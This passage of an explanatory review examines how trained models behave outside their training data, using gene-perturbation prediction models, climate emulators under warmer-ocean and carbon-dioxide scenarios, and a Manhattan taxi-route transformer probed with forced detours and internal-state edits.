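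The additive baseline does well because most effects roughly add up. Across the 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, the researchers found 5,035 clear departures from additivity, about 4% of the possible total. These interactions are the main reason to study pairs, since the single-gene experiments are enough to predict the additive effects. In the table, gene 1 shows a *buffering* interaction (the combined effect is smaller than the sum) and gene 2 shows a *synergistic* one (the combined effect is larger).

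None of the models was better at finding interactions than the "no change" baseline, which in effect predicts that the two edits cancel completely. The models mostly predicted buffering and rarely predicted synergy, and correct predictions of synergy were even rarer. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction for every perturbation.

### Predicting the average for a new gene

To test predictions for single genes absent from training, the researchers used three CRISPR interference datasets, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a line of retinal cells. The simplest baseline predicted the mean expression across all the training edits for every new gene. No deep-learning model consistently beat this baseline or a simple linear model.

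Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, offer the explanation that cells with different genes edited look much alike apart from the target genes. Their baseline predicts the mean for every gene except the target, which it sets to zero for CRISPR interference and to twice its usual level for CRISPR activation. On all three datasets they tested, this baseline predicted changes across the whole set of genes better than GEARS and scGPT, although it contains no information about how one gene affects another. They also retrained scGPT from random starting weights, without its pretraining on millions of cells, and its average score changed by 0.004, well within chance.

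Pretraining on interventions was more useful. The linear model consistently outperformed every other method when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues derived its description of each edited gene from experiments in the other cell line. Each edit was new to the cell line being tested, but the model had information about its effects in the other line. Predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines.

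### A shift that all edited cells share

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, examined why such an uninformative baseline scores so well. We can write the change caused by editing gene g, relative to controls, as

Δ_g = s + d_g,

where s is the average change across all edits and d_g is what is specific to g. They call the consistent difference between edited and control cells *systematic variation*. In RPE1 cells, for example, 46% of edited cells were in the G1 phase of the cell cycle, before DNA copying begins, compared with 25% of controls. Many edits destabilise the chromosomes, and RPE1 cells tend to respond by halting division. The choice of genes can also create a shared shift. If researchers edit only genes involved in one stress response, many of the edits will have similar effects.

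A shared shift can therefore be a real effect of editing, and a model that predicts it may be right about the average edited cell. But predicting the shift doesn't help a biologist choose which gene to edit. Researchers often score models by the correlation between predicted and measured changes from controls. When s is large, a model can score well by predicting s for every edit. Across ten datasets, the models' scores correlated with the amount of systematic variation at 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS.

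Systema removes the shared part by measuring changes from the average edited cell instead of the average control. Suppose the average edit changes two genes by −1.0 and +1.0, and editing A changes them by −1.1 and +0.8. The mean baseline predicts −1.0 and +1.0 for A, which looks almost perfect when changes are measured from controls. But A's true changes from the average edited cell are −0.1 and −0.2, and the baseline predicts zero for both.

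With this reference, every method had low scores for new single genes, and scGPT was only slightly ahead. A second test checks whether the prediction for an edit is closer to the measured result of that edit than to those of other edits. On average, the models barely exceeded the mean baseline. But scGPT did noticeably better for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins, where editing related genes produces strong and similar responses. It also partly distinguished edits that cause high chromosomal instability from those that cause little, with an AUC of 0.73, while the other methods were near chance.

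### Do the scores hide real skill?

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, agree that comparisons with controls can be misleading, but they think common metrics also make good models look bad. Most genes barely respond to a given edit, so if a metric counts every gene equally, a model can score well by staying close to the average, even if it misses the few genes that respond strongly. The mean baseline does poorly on their alternative metric, which gives more weight to genes that change. They also estimate the best attainable score with a positive control, which resamples cells that received the same edit, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* likewise attributes the negative results largely to the metrics.

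These arguments are persuasive about the mean baseline, but beating it is a low standard. A model that beats it has learned something about how edits differ, but its predictions may still be too inaccurate to replace an experiment.

Focusing on the genes that change can also introduce errors. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) describe one in a common procedure in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*. Many models predict a single average profile for each edit. To decide which predicted changes are statistically significant, the evaluation software copies this profile once for each measured cell and compares the copies with control cells, as if the copies were independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 controls, this makes the test statistic about 7.6 times larger without adding any information. In their comparisons, 67% of predicted changes counted as significant,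 including some tiny ones. Changing the number of genes included in the evaluation also changed which model had the highest precision, a common metric, in up to 87% of cases.

### New genes in a familiar cell line

Models can now beat the mean for new single genes, given enough data and a good description of each gene. The clearest evidence comes from *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 600 models. Its main dataset covers four cell lines with about 2,000 edits each. Most of the models were simple and predicted the effect of a new edit by averaging the measured effects of editing the most similar genes. The models differed mainly in how they defined similarity.

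Descriptions based on networks of known protein interactions worked best. In K562 cells, the best description closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline's error and the estimated limit set by experimental noise. Descriptions from models of DNA or protein sequences were generally weaker. Some descriptions from foundation models of gene expression, including scGPT, beat a simple statistical summary of control cells but not the interaction networks. On the smaller K562 dataset of single genes and pairs described above, Cole and colleagues also found little benefit over simple baselines, so the choice of data explains part of the disagreement between studies.

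Panagopoulos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after limiting the effect of the copying error. They compared eight methods on six datasets, always holding out all the data on the test genes. The best overall was a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used gene descriptions from Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. The catalogue summarises decades of research, probably including experiments that disabled some of the test genes, so the model may have had some information about these edits even though their data were held out.

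*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) describes the large perturbation model, or LPM, which was trained on many kinds of experiment at once. LPM learns a separate vector for each edit or drug, each measurement and each experimental setting, and uses these vectors to predict the results of new combinations. It outperformed GEARS, CPA, scGPT and several other methods, and its accuracy improved with more training data. But each test held out results from only one setting, and LPM trained on all the data from the others. It could therefore learn about an edit from its effects in another cell line, while several competitors trained only on the target setting. The standard version cannot make predictions for an edit or cell type that is completely absent from its training data. When Panagopoulos and colleagues tested LPM on genes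 held out of training, it did not match the best random forests.

Accuracy also depends on which part of the response matters. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. For unseen edits to single genes, the correlation between predicted and measured expression was above 0.95 in most datasets, partly because many edits change expression very little. Identifying which genes responded was much harder. PerturbNet, which generates a varied population of cells, had an average overlap of 0.56 with the measured set of responding genes, while most other methods failed in several datasets.

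Genes unlike those in the training data remain difficult. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on randomly chosen test genes and on genes whose proteins were less similar to those in training. For the less similar genes, the overlap between the predicted and measured lists of the 50 most affected genes was 23% lower. The average squared error was also about 10% lower, so anyone checking only that error would have seen an improvement.

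### New pairs and new kinds of cell

Models still don't reliably beat simple baselines for new gene pairs. Li and colleagues found that additive and linear baselines often outperformed more complex models when the training data included one or both genes. PerturbNet was again better at finding which genes responded. Mao and colleagues counted how often the models predicted the wrong direction for the genes with the largest measured changes.

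| Genes of the pair that appeared in training | Wrong direction, strongest 1% of changes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 36% |
| One | 29% |
| Both | 23% |

Even when both genes had appeared in training, the overlap for the 50 most affected genes was below 0.20 for every model.

The third test applies a familiar treatment to an unfamiliar kind of cell. Li and colleagues found no method that worked consistently. Success depended both on how similar the cells were before treatment and on whether they responded in the same way. In a dataset on the immune response to a bacterial molecule, predictions transferred well, even between species, because much of that response is shared. This case is close to a covariate shift. In another dataset, predictions of drug effects transferred poorly between cell types that looked similar. That may be a concept shift, which measurements of the untreated cells might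 not reveal.

The choice of metric can hide this failure. When Mao and colleagues tested on cell lines less similar to the training lines, the overlap in the most affected genes fell by 21%, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes fell by only 3%. Simple methods are also competitive here. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports this result for a calibration method that applies the effect of one stimulus to new groups of cells in four datasets.

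Adding training data doesn't always improve predictions, even when the data comes from the same cell line. Mao and colleagues trained models to predict a K562 experiment and then added data from other K562 experiments. Adding one dataset from an earlier study improved all six accuracy measures on average, but adding another from the same study made all six worse. Adjusting the datasets so that their control cells matched helped more reliably, raising the share of changes predicted in the right direction from 57% to between 61% and 63%.

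### Setting a gene's input to zero

Some researchers have tried to use models trained only on unedited cells to predict the effects of edits. Most foundation models of gene expression learn by predicting the expression of a cell's hidden genes from the rest, as Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*. To simulate a knockout, a researcher sets one gene's input to zero and reads the model's predictions for the others.

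This procedure is closer to describing cells in which the gene is naturally off than to predicting what would happen if someone disabled it. Suppose a regulator R is active in half of all cells and switches on genes A and B, which do not affect each other. In unedited cells, A is off only when R is off, so B is off too, and P(B on|A off) = 0. Knocking out A does not affect R or B, so P(B on|do(A off)) = 0.5, the same as without the edit. A model that predicts B from A would wrongly predict a large effect on B. It could also wrongly predict that R is off.

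Including R among the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem. Setting A to zero in a cell where R is active creates a combination that never occurs in the unedited data, so the model's prediction depends on how it extrapolates. Sequencing also misses many RNA molecules, so a zero in the training data may mean that the gene was active but undetected. After a real knockout, the rest of the cell has time to adjust, while the simulated knockout starts with every other gene at its old level.

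A model trained on measured edits can learn to treat the zeroed input as a label for the edit and associate it with the effects measured in experiments. Cole and colleagues fine-tuned a small expression model this way and predicted the effects of new edits in K562 cells more accurately than they did with the same model's fixed gene descriptions. Fine-tuning the same model on the same measurements in a different way made its predictions worse.

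## Climate emulators asked about a warmer ocean

Nobody can run a randomised trial on the Earth's climate, so scientists mostly use physics-based models to predict the effects of a warmer ocean or more carbon dioxide. These models solve equations for the motion of air and water, and approximate processes that are too small to resolve, such as individual clouds. They are slow and need a lot of computing power. An emulator is a trained model that imitates a physical system, or a slower simulator of it, with much less computation. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that the atmospheric emulator ACE2 runs about 130 times as fast as a physics-based model that it imitates.

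### From six-hour steps to a climate

Many emulators learn from a reanalysis, usually ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. Let x(t) be the state of the atmosphere at time t, including the temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a global grid. Developers train a network to predict x(t+Δt) from x(t), where Δt is often six hours. To simulate a longer period, they feed each prediction back in as the next input. A 40-year simulation takes about 58,000 six-hour steps.

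Climate is the statistics of weather over many years, but training penalises errors over a few days at most. The version of an emulator with the lowest training error therefore doesn't always have the most realistic climate. Beucler and colleagues recommend running multi-year simulations during training and using their statistics to choose between versions.

Even a realistic present climate doesn't establish how an emulator will respond to a *forcing*, an outside influence such as added carbon dioxide. A model with one variable shows why. Let x be the departure of some temperature from its average, and let it change according to

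dx = −a·x dt + σ dW,

where a is the rate at which departures fade, dW is random noise standing for the weather, and σ is the strength of that noise. Over a long run, x follows a normal distribution with variance σ²/(2a). A steady push of strength f shifts its average by f/a.

| | True system | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of fading, a | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Noise strength, σ² | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Variance without forcing | 1 | 1 |
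| Shift in the average when f = 1 | 2 | 4 |

This emulator reproduces the average temperature and the frequency of every extreme, but it responds twice as strongly to forcing as it should.

### Predicting the response to any small forcing

Nobody can test an emulator on every possible forcing, because there are infinitely many. Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, proposes testing the emulator's responses to brief perturbations instead, because its response to any small forcing can be calculated from them. The method comes from linear response theory, a branch of statistical physics.

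The experimenter picks many starting states from a long simulation and makes a copy of each. In the copies, they increase one variable, x_j, by a small amount Δ_j, such as 1% of its standard deviation. They then run both sets forward and compare the averages. The *impulse response operator* is

R_kj(t) = [⟨A(x_k(t))⟩_pushed − ⟨A(x_k(t))⟩_control] / Δ_j,

in the limit of a very small push. The angle brackets denote the average over all the runs. A is the quantity of interest, which can be x_k itself or its squared distance from the mean. The first choice gives the response of the mean, and the second gives the response of the variance.

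A forcing that lasts for some time is a series of small pushes, and the effect of each one changes over time as R describes. If f_j(t) is the strength of the push on variable j at time t, adding up the effects gives

change in ⟨A(x_k(t))⟩ = Σ_j ∫₀ᵗ R_kj(τ) f_j(t−τ) dτ.

In the one-variable model, R(t) = e^(−at). A steady push f then changes the average by f(1 − e^(−at))/a, which approaches the f/a in the table. The formula also works for non-linear systems if the forcing is small enough that the response is proportional to it.

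The fluctuation-dissipation theorem sometimes lets us calculate R from an unforced record alone. In the one-variable model, R(t) equals the correlation between x and its value a time t earlier. Departures fade half as fast in the emulator as in the true system, so comparing this correlation in the two would have revealed the error. But the theorem requires that the recorded variables include everything that matters for what happens next. It also covers only pushes on those variables, so we would still need to know how strongly carbon dioxide pushes on each of them, much as passive brain recordings leave the input gain unknown.

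### One slow variable and two fast ones

Falasca used a system with three variables to find out what goes wrong when some of them are missing from the data. The system has the same kinds of terms as equations for large-scale atmospheric flow:

dx₁ = (−2x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃ + x₁x₂) dt

dx₂ = (−b·x₁ − x₁² − 0.6x₂/ε) dt + (1.2/√ε) dW₂

dx₃ = (−c·x₁ − 0.4x₃/ε) dt + (0.8/√ε) dW₃

If ε is small, x₂ and x₃ fluctuate much faster than x₁, just as weather changes much faster than the ocean. The training simulations had ten million steps, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure.

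In one test, all three variables changed at similar speeds (ε = 1), and the emulators received all of them. A neural network with added noise reproduced the distribution of each variable and responded accurately to pushes on x₁, in both mean and variance. It also did well when Falasca applied a slowly growing force to x₁. A linear model got the mean response roughly right, but its variance did not change, because in a linear model with constant noise a push moves every run by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged.

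In the other test, ε was 0.01 and the emulators received only x₁. With b = 0.2, the terms containing x₂ in the first equation add up to (0.2 + x₁)x₂. The hidden x₂ therefore acts on x₁ like random noise whose strength depends on x₁. Moving x₁ from 0 to 0.2 doubles that strength, so a push can change the spread of the runs as well as their centre.

Falasca trained two networks that differed only in their noise. The emulator with noise of constant strength got the distribution of x₁ wrong and failed to reproduce the response of the variance. The emulator with noise that depended on x₁ came much closer to the correct distribution, and its variance responded in roughly the right way. Both had the same mean response, which faded too slowly, so checking only the mean would not have shown that one emulator was better.

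The slow fading occurred because x₂ and x₃ carry traces of earlier values of x₁, which an emulator that receives only the current value can't use. Averaging the data over ten time steps removed much of this memory. The emulator with variable noise, retrained on these averages, closely matched the size of the variance response. This approach requires observing the slow variable, because a model of x₂ or x₃ alone could not treat the rest of the system as noise. Choosing suitable variables and an averaging period is much harder in a real climate, where there is no clear gap between fast and slow processes.

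Leaving out fast variables can make forecasts more accurate while distorting other behaviour. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a standard test system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. Networks that received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had forecast errors about one-seventh as large as those of networks trained on the complete data. But the slow-variable networks lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow so quickly that measuring that state more precisely adds little forecasting time. The networks trained on the complete data showed something close to this effect.

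The weather model Pangu-Weather follows the same pattern. Its forecasts are skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps and only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, but small differences between runs grow more realistically with the shorter steps. Errors can also accumulate over more steps when each step is shorter, which may explain part of the drop in skill. The butterfly effect concerns how individual runs diverge, so an emulator that lacks it could still have the right average response to a steady forcing. But forecast accuracy is not a reliable sign that an emulator responds realistically to disturbances.

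### Carbon dioxide as a clock

To test emulators on forcing, developers must decide which forcings to include as inputs. Even a seemingly obvious choice such as carbon dioxide can cause problems, because its concentration has risen so steadily that each value nearly identifies the year. An emulator can memorise from the carbon dioxide value when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. This lowers the training error without teaching the emulator anything about the effect of carbon dioxide.

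The organisers of the AI Model Intercomparison Project, a shared test, therefore excluded carbon dioxide and all other human influences on radiation. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results. Each emulator simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperature, sea ice and seasonal cycle of sunlight. The emulators had to infer any long-term warming of the air from the warming of the sea. They could do this whether or not the sea physically caused it, because air and sea temperatures rose together.

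One entry, ACE2.1-ERA5, reproduced the warming trend poorly, although an earlier version had captured it. Henn and colleagues think the likely reason is that ACE2.1-ERA5, unlike the earlier version, does not take carbon dioxide as an input. If so, the earlier version's accurate trend depended partly on an input that could have been serving as a proxy for the date.

### Eight emulators and a warmer ocean

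Six groups submitted eight emulators, trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 (one group used slightly different years). The emulators did well in most respects. Their average climates were typically closer to ERA5 than the average climate of CM4, a physics-based model, although nobody had tuned CM4 to match ERA5. They also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño.

The groups then repeated the simulations with the ocean uniformly warmer, first by 2 K and then by 4 K relative to the original runs. No observations exist for these cases, so Henn and colleagues compared the results with CM4 and with the general predictions of physics-based models. Those models generally predict that air over the ocean warms about as much as the water and that air over land warms more.

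| Emulator | Warming in 2015–2024, compared with ERA5 | Sea temperature input at land points | Air temperature with a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Closer | None needed, combined with separate land values | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Closer | Interpolated from the sea, and warmed with it | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Closer | Fixed average, not warmed | Warms, but without extra warming over land |
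| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | None needed, combined with separate land values | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Fixed at 290 K, not warmed | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Fixed average, not warmed | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

A uniformly warmer ocean lies outside the support of the training data, so part of each response comes from the emulator's architecture. How an emulator fills in missing sea temperatures over land may also matter. If the filled-in values stay fixed while the sea warms by 4 K, the input contains a contrast between land and sea that was absent from training. DLESyM avoided this, but the warmed input over land may have contributed to its warming there. Filling can't be the whole explanation, because ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM handled land in similar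 ways and had opposite results.

Excluding carbon dioxide doesn't obviously explain the cooling either. If an emulator is given only sea temperature, its learned response to the sea should include carbon dioxide's share of past warming, making it respond too strongly to a warmer ocean. But the three failing emulators responded too weakly. They also had the weakest warming in 2015–2024, which suggests that a model's recent trend is a better warning sign than its average climate, though the evidence is weak because there are only eight emulators and some are closely related.

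### Varying carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately

Giving an emulator carbon dioxide as an input creates a different problem, because the historical record doesn't separate the effect of carbon dioxide from that of sea warming. Suppose carbon dioxide and sea temperature both rose by one unit over the record, and the air warms by 0.9 for each unit of sea warming and 0.1 for each unit of carbon dioxide. A rule that assigns 0.5 to each fits the record just as well. If we hold carbon dioxide at its starting level and let the sea warm as observed, the true rule gives 90% of the observed air warming and the other rule gives 50%.

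Beucler and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind with a version of ACE2 trained to imitate SHiELD, a physics-based model. When the experimenters fixed carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but kept the observed sea temperatures, the emulator's warming trend was unrealistically small, apparently because it had learned to link too much of the warming to carbon dioxide.

Another version, ACE2-SOM, learned from simulations of settled climates with one, two and four times the present carbon dioxide. It correctly predicted the climate at three times the present level, including the frequency of extreme rain. But when the experimenters suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, its atmosphere adjusted to the fully warmed climate within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed enough. The emulator also failed to conserve energy. In its training data, quadrupled carbon dioxide had always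 occurred with a warm ocean.

To break the correlation, the developers ran SHiELD with gradually changing sea temperatures and randomly chosen carbon dioxide levels, and added these simulations to the training data. The resulting emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, separated the two effects better on combinations left out of training. It was about as accurate as before on the earlier tests, although it learned from roughly 25% fewer samples than either predecessor. As with the digits in random colours, unfamiliar combinations helped more than additional data of the old kind.

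Only a simulator can supply such combinations, so this remedy can make an emulator match SHiELD but can't show that SHiELD simulates the Earth's climate correctly. Physics-based models still give different estimates of how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause.

### Warming one patch of ocean at a time

Where the ocean warms matters as well as how much it warms. Low clouds over the cool eastern Pacific reflect sunlight, and warming the water there thins them, so the planet absorbs more energy. Warming the western Pacific heats the air high above the tropics, which helps low clouds form further east, so the planet absorbs less. Climate scientists call this the *pattern effect*. They measure it by warming one patch of ocean at a time in an atmospheric model and recording the change in radiation at the top of the atmosphere. The resulting map of sensitivities is called a Green's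 function.

Falasca describes an experiment by Van Loon and colleagues in which a version of ACE2 trained on ERA5 failed to quantitatively reproduce the relation between sea temperature and radiation. Wu and colleagues later showed that developers can address the problem in this case. Falasca accepts that result but argues that it is still hard to get reliable responses from a general-purpose emulator, and that each success may apply to only one question.

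Falasca's alternative is a reduced model built to answer a single question. It describes each month's climate with 21 numbers: the strengths of 20 recurring patterns of sea temperature, and the average net radiation at the top of the atmosphere. Monthly averaging smooths out the atmosphere's fast adjustment to the sea, which takes about 20 days in the tropics. A network represents everything left out as noise that depends on the current state. The training data came from a 600-year CM4 simulation with constant carbon dioxide, so carbon dioxide could not indicate the date or confound the relationships the model learned.

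Falasca then gave the reduced model sea temperatures from two CM4 simulations with increased carbon dioxide and compared its radiation predictions with CM4's results, after subtracting carbon dioxide's direct effect on radiation from the latter. In the simulation where carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, the reduced model's radiation trend was −0.034 watts per square metre per year, about a fifth weaker than CM4's −0.043. With long-term changes removed, the correlation between predicted and simulated yearly radiation was 0.70 in this simulation and 0.74 in the one where carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. Falasca also changed each temperature pattern slightly and averaged the responses over a million starting states. This produced the expected map, with opposite effects in the eastern and western Pacific.

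These results concern the mean response over one month. The model's fluctuations did not fade at the right rate, so its longer-term responses are less trustworthy. The response of the variance changed whenever Falasca retrained the noise, so Falasca did not report it. The 7,200 months of data were too few to learn the noise accurately, and real observations cover a much shorter period.

### How error grows with the size of the shift

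The warm-ocean tests cover only a few scenarios. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used the seasons to create many more. They trained each network on one season in one region and tested it on the other three. To measure the size of the shift between two sets of inputs, they used the energy distance,

ED = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X and X′ are random draws from one set, Y and Y′ are random draws from the other, and E denotes an average. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

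Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the researchers divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season. If a winter-trained network has an error of 6 on summer data and a summer-trained network has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5. Seven network designs, four seasons, four regions and three random starts gave 336 trained networks and 1,008 tests. The ratio tended to rise with the energy distance in every region and for every design. There were exceptions, and for some outputs, training on another season gave a lower error than training on the test season.

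These networks predict the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes from large-scale conditions, within a physics-based model that simulates the rest of the atmosphere. The study measured error in single predictions, so it doesn't show how errors would build up over a long simulation.

To test whether seasons are a fair substitute for climate change, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained up to 200 simpler networks to predict monthly rainfall. Designs that performed better under the shift from the cool season to the warm one also tended to perform better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025, and the relation was statistically significant in three of four regions. But a change of season is mostly a covariate shift, with the same physics acting on different inputs, and carbon dioxide hardly changes between winter and summer. A seasonal test could therefore miss errors like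 ACE2's, which came from confusion between carbon dioxide and sea temperature.

### Removing all the sea ice

Emulators can also give sensible results in conditions far from their training data. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS*, Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) tested a European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model of the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and ocean surface. They removed all the sea ice from the starting state, warmed the previously ice-covered water by up to 2 K, and ran the model for two months.

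The ice returned gradually, starting in the hemisphere where it was winter. It reappeared first in the Arctic when the run began in February and first in the Antarctic when the run began in August. Its area recovered faster than its volume, as expected, because new ice starts thin and then insulates the water beneath it. The training data included cold open water freezing in winter but no Earth without sea ice, so the model may have combined familiar local processes in an unfamiliar global state.

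A related model that did not include sea ice as a variable did less well. Hahner and colleagues gave it a calm ocean with a few isolated patches of long waves. The waves crossed the ocean realistically and the wind raised new ones, but the edge of the Antarctic ice, where waves die out, was too far north. The model had apparently been inferring the position of the ice from the usual wave pattern, which the researchers had removed.

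Changing a starting state is also an easier test than changing a forcing, because the model can return to conditions like those in its training data. The same system consistently predicted sea levels that were too low. Hahner and colleagues suggest that it was drifting back towards the average of its training period, during which the sea had been rising.

Even a correct value can cause problems if it doesn't fit the rest of the state. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) repeatedly replaced the temperatures in four weather models with values from a reanalysis. The models generally adjusted other variables in a sensible direction, though by very different amounts. But GraphCast became unstable when they replaced temperatures at all 37 of its levels, and recovered when they left out the top 11.

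### Keeping some of the physics

Hybrid models use physical equations for the processes that scientists understand well and trained networks for the rest. Beucler and colleagues argue that this makes them more likely to be accurate in unfamiliar climates, because energy and mass are still conserved there. The equations can also separate effects that occur together in the historical record. Clouds respond both to warmer air and directly to the heat that greenhouse gases trap, and the two have increased together. A model that calculates radiation from physical laws can still separate their effects if, for example, geoengineering cooled the planet while carbon dioxide stayed high.

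A network can probably learn a process safely if today's data cover most of the conditions that a warmer world will produce. Snow probably meets this test because it already falls in a wide range of temperatures and humidities, from the tropics to the poles and from valleys to mountain tops. CliMA, a hybrid model, therefore uses a network to learn how snow behaves and equations to conserve its water and energy. Clouds are harder, so CliMA's developers often train those components on detailed simulations before adjusting them to observations.

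The test results only partly support this approach. NeuralGCM, which combines equations for large-scale air movement with trained networks, responded well to the warmer ocean, but so did DLESyM, which is entirely learned. The networks that Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested are components for hybrid models, yet they lost accuracy as the seasons changed.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also measured how relying more heavily on physics affects accuracy. They predicted radiation at the Earth's surface with a set of physical formulas that had only 38 adjustable numbers. The formulas' accuracy held up much better across seasons than any network's, but they were substantially less accurate in the season used for training. A compromise used separate small networks for clear and cloudy skies, each with only the inputs that matter physically in those conditions. It performed better in new seasons than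 the other networks and was more accurate than the formulas in the training season.

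## A route-predicting transformer forced to take detours

Scientists who test a climate emulator on a warmer ocean have no observations to compare it with. Taxi routes are easier to check, because a street map shows which turns are legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn of a taxi ride in Manhattan. When the researchers forced detours, the models produced many impossible routes, and the researchers concluded that the models had no coherent map of the city. Two years later, other researchers found a largely accurate map inside one of these models.

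### Learning Manhattan from lists of turns

Each training route has a starting point, a destination, a series of compass directions such as N or SW, and a marker for the end of the ride. The models are not given the real map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, so they have to infer it from the routes.

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. The first has 2.9 million shortest routes between places where real taxis picked up and dropped off passengers. The second has 31 million routes that are shortest when streets have random delays that imitate traffic. The third has 91 million random walks, which start at any intersection and take random legal turns.

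On ordinary tests, nearly all of the models' top predictions were legal turns, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks them at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

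The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so exactly the same continuations are legal after both. They sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model gave every step a probability above 1% after the other route. The random-walk model passed about half the time, and the other two 10% of the time or less.

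They also reconstructed a map from each model's output, using routes between 6,400 random pairs of places. The reconstruction algorithm draws the real streets as long as a route is legal. At an illegal turn, it adds a false street and picks the endpoint that keeps as much of the remaining route valid as possible. Even the random-walk model's map was full of streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they took valid routes and changed one direction in 20% of them, to match the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The map from these corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random copying errors could not explain the model's map.

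### The detour test

In the detour test, the model generates a route one turn at a time, but at each turn there is a fixed chance that the experimenters replace its choice. The harsher version substitutes the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The destination always remains reachable within 100 moves. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
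|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with random delays | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

With randomly chosen legal turns instead, the random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time at the highest detour rate.

The shortest-route model appears to have rarely recovered from even one detour. Its training routes have about 38 turns on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of rides of that length would have no detour, which is close to the 66% that succeeded. A ride that heads away from its destination is outside the support of this model's training data, whereas random walks include many such rides. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* gives a similar explanation, that random data may show a model a wider variety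 of possible next steps.

A detour doesn't change the streets, and which turns are legal still depends only on where the taxi is. Detours are therefore a covariate shift for predicting legal turns, and a model that always used an accurate map correctly would be unaffected. Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

### Looking for the map inside the model

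In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reply that a model could also fail because it has an accurate map but loses track of its position on it. They examined the large random-walk model, which has 48 layers. At each layer, its internal state after a turn is a list of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection v, they calculated

u_v = (average state when the taxi is at v) − (average state over all positions).

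Each intersection has its own direction in the space of internal states. The taxi's position was read from a new state by finding the intersection whose average state was closest. On held-out rides, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

Being able to read a position from the model doesn't establish that the model uses it, so Beckmann and colleagues also edited the position. They chose pairs of intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but require different turns to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the internal state h at one layer to

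h − 1.5u_X + 1.5u_T.

If this state determines the model's choice, the next turn should be the one that leads from T to the destination. The model chose that turn in 93% of 200 test cases with the edit, in none without it, and in 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of 4,202 intersections.

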